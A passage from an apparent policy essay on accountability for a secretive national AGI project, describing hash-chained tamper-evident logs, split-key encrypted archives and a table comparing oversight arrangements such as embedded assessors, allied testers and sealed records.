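Here rₜ is the new record, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. Changing one word in an old record would change its fingerprint and every later one. Each day the project would deposit the newest fingerprint with institutions its leaders do not control, such as a foreign court or a newspaper. An inspector who obtained the log years later could recalculate the chain and check it against the deposited fingerprints.

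The fingerprints need not reveal anything. The project would add a long random number to each record, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry such as "test failed" and check the guess against the fingerprint. Even the project's existence could stay hidden if the national archives published one daily fingerprint covering the records of many agencies.

A fingerprint can prove that somebody altered or removed a record, but it cannot restore the record. If the CIA had deposited fingerprints of its interrogation tapes, investigators could have proved that the tapes existed but still could not have watched them. The project would therefore have to store encrypted copies elsewhere as well. It could divide the key among five holders, including a court and the legislature, so that any three could open the archive. A leader who controlled two holders could neither read the archive nor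 stop the other three from opening it.

These methods protect what people wrote, even if it was false. A perfect log would have preserved the NSA's false description of its alert list. Records that machines produce automatically, such as saved versions of the model and measurements of chip use, would be more reliable than reports written for a supervisor, and would let later inspectors repeat parts of the training. But a leader could still run the worst experiments on machines that kept no log.

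Such an archive would do little to stop a disaster that unfolds in weeks. It might deter officials who expect to leave office and face questions, but not a leader who expects AGI to keep him in power. It would help engineers, because no one could quietly remove their objections from the log after they had left.

### How the arrangements compare

Each arrangement removes a different weakness of purely internal checks, so some would work better together. For example, embedded assessors could confirm that the log was complete, and sealed records could preserve their objections after the leadership sent the assessors away. All the arrangements still need the leadership's consent at the start.

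| Arrangement | Finding technical error | Restraining the leadership | Assuring outsiders | Weakness it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors who can publish | Strong | Some, through publicity | Some for the public, little for a rival | Assessors' careers depend on the project |
| Embedded assessors under classification | Strong | Little, unless they report to legislators | None | The same, in part |
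| An allied government's testers | Good, within agreed tests | Some, through the ally | The ally, but hardly a rival | The leadership can dismiss the testers |
| Thousands of outside researchers | Strong for visible faults, weak for hidden loyalties | Some, because the public knows more | Some | Too few people see the evidence |
| A multinational project | Good | Strong, unless the host seizes the site | Members only | One leadership controls every appointment |
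| Sealed records | Useful later | Some, if leaders expect to lose office | Possible later | The leadership can destroy or rewrite evidence |
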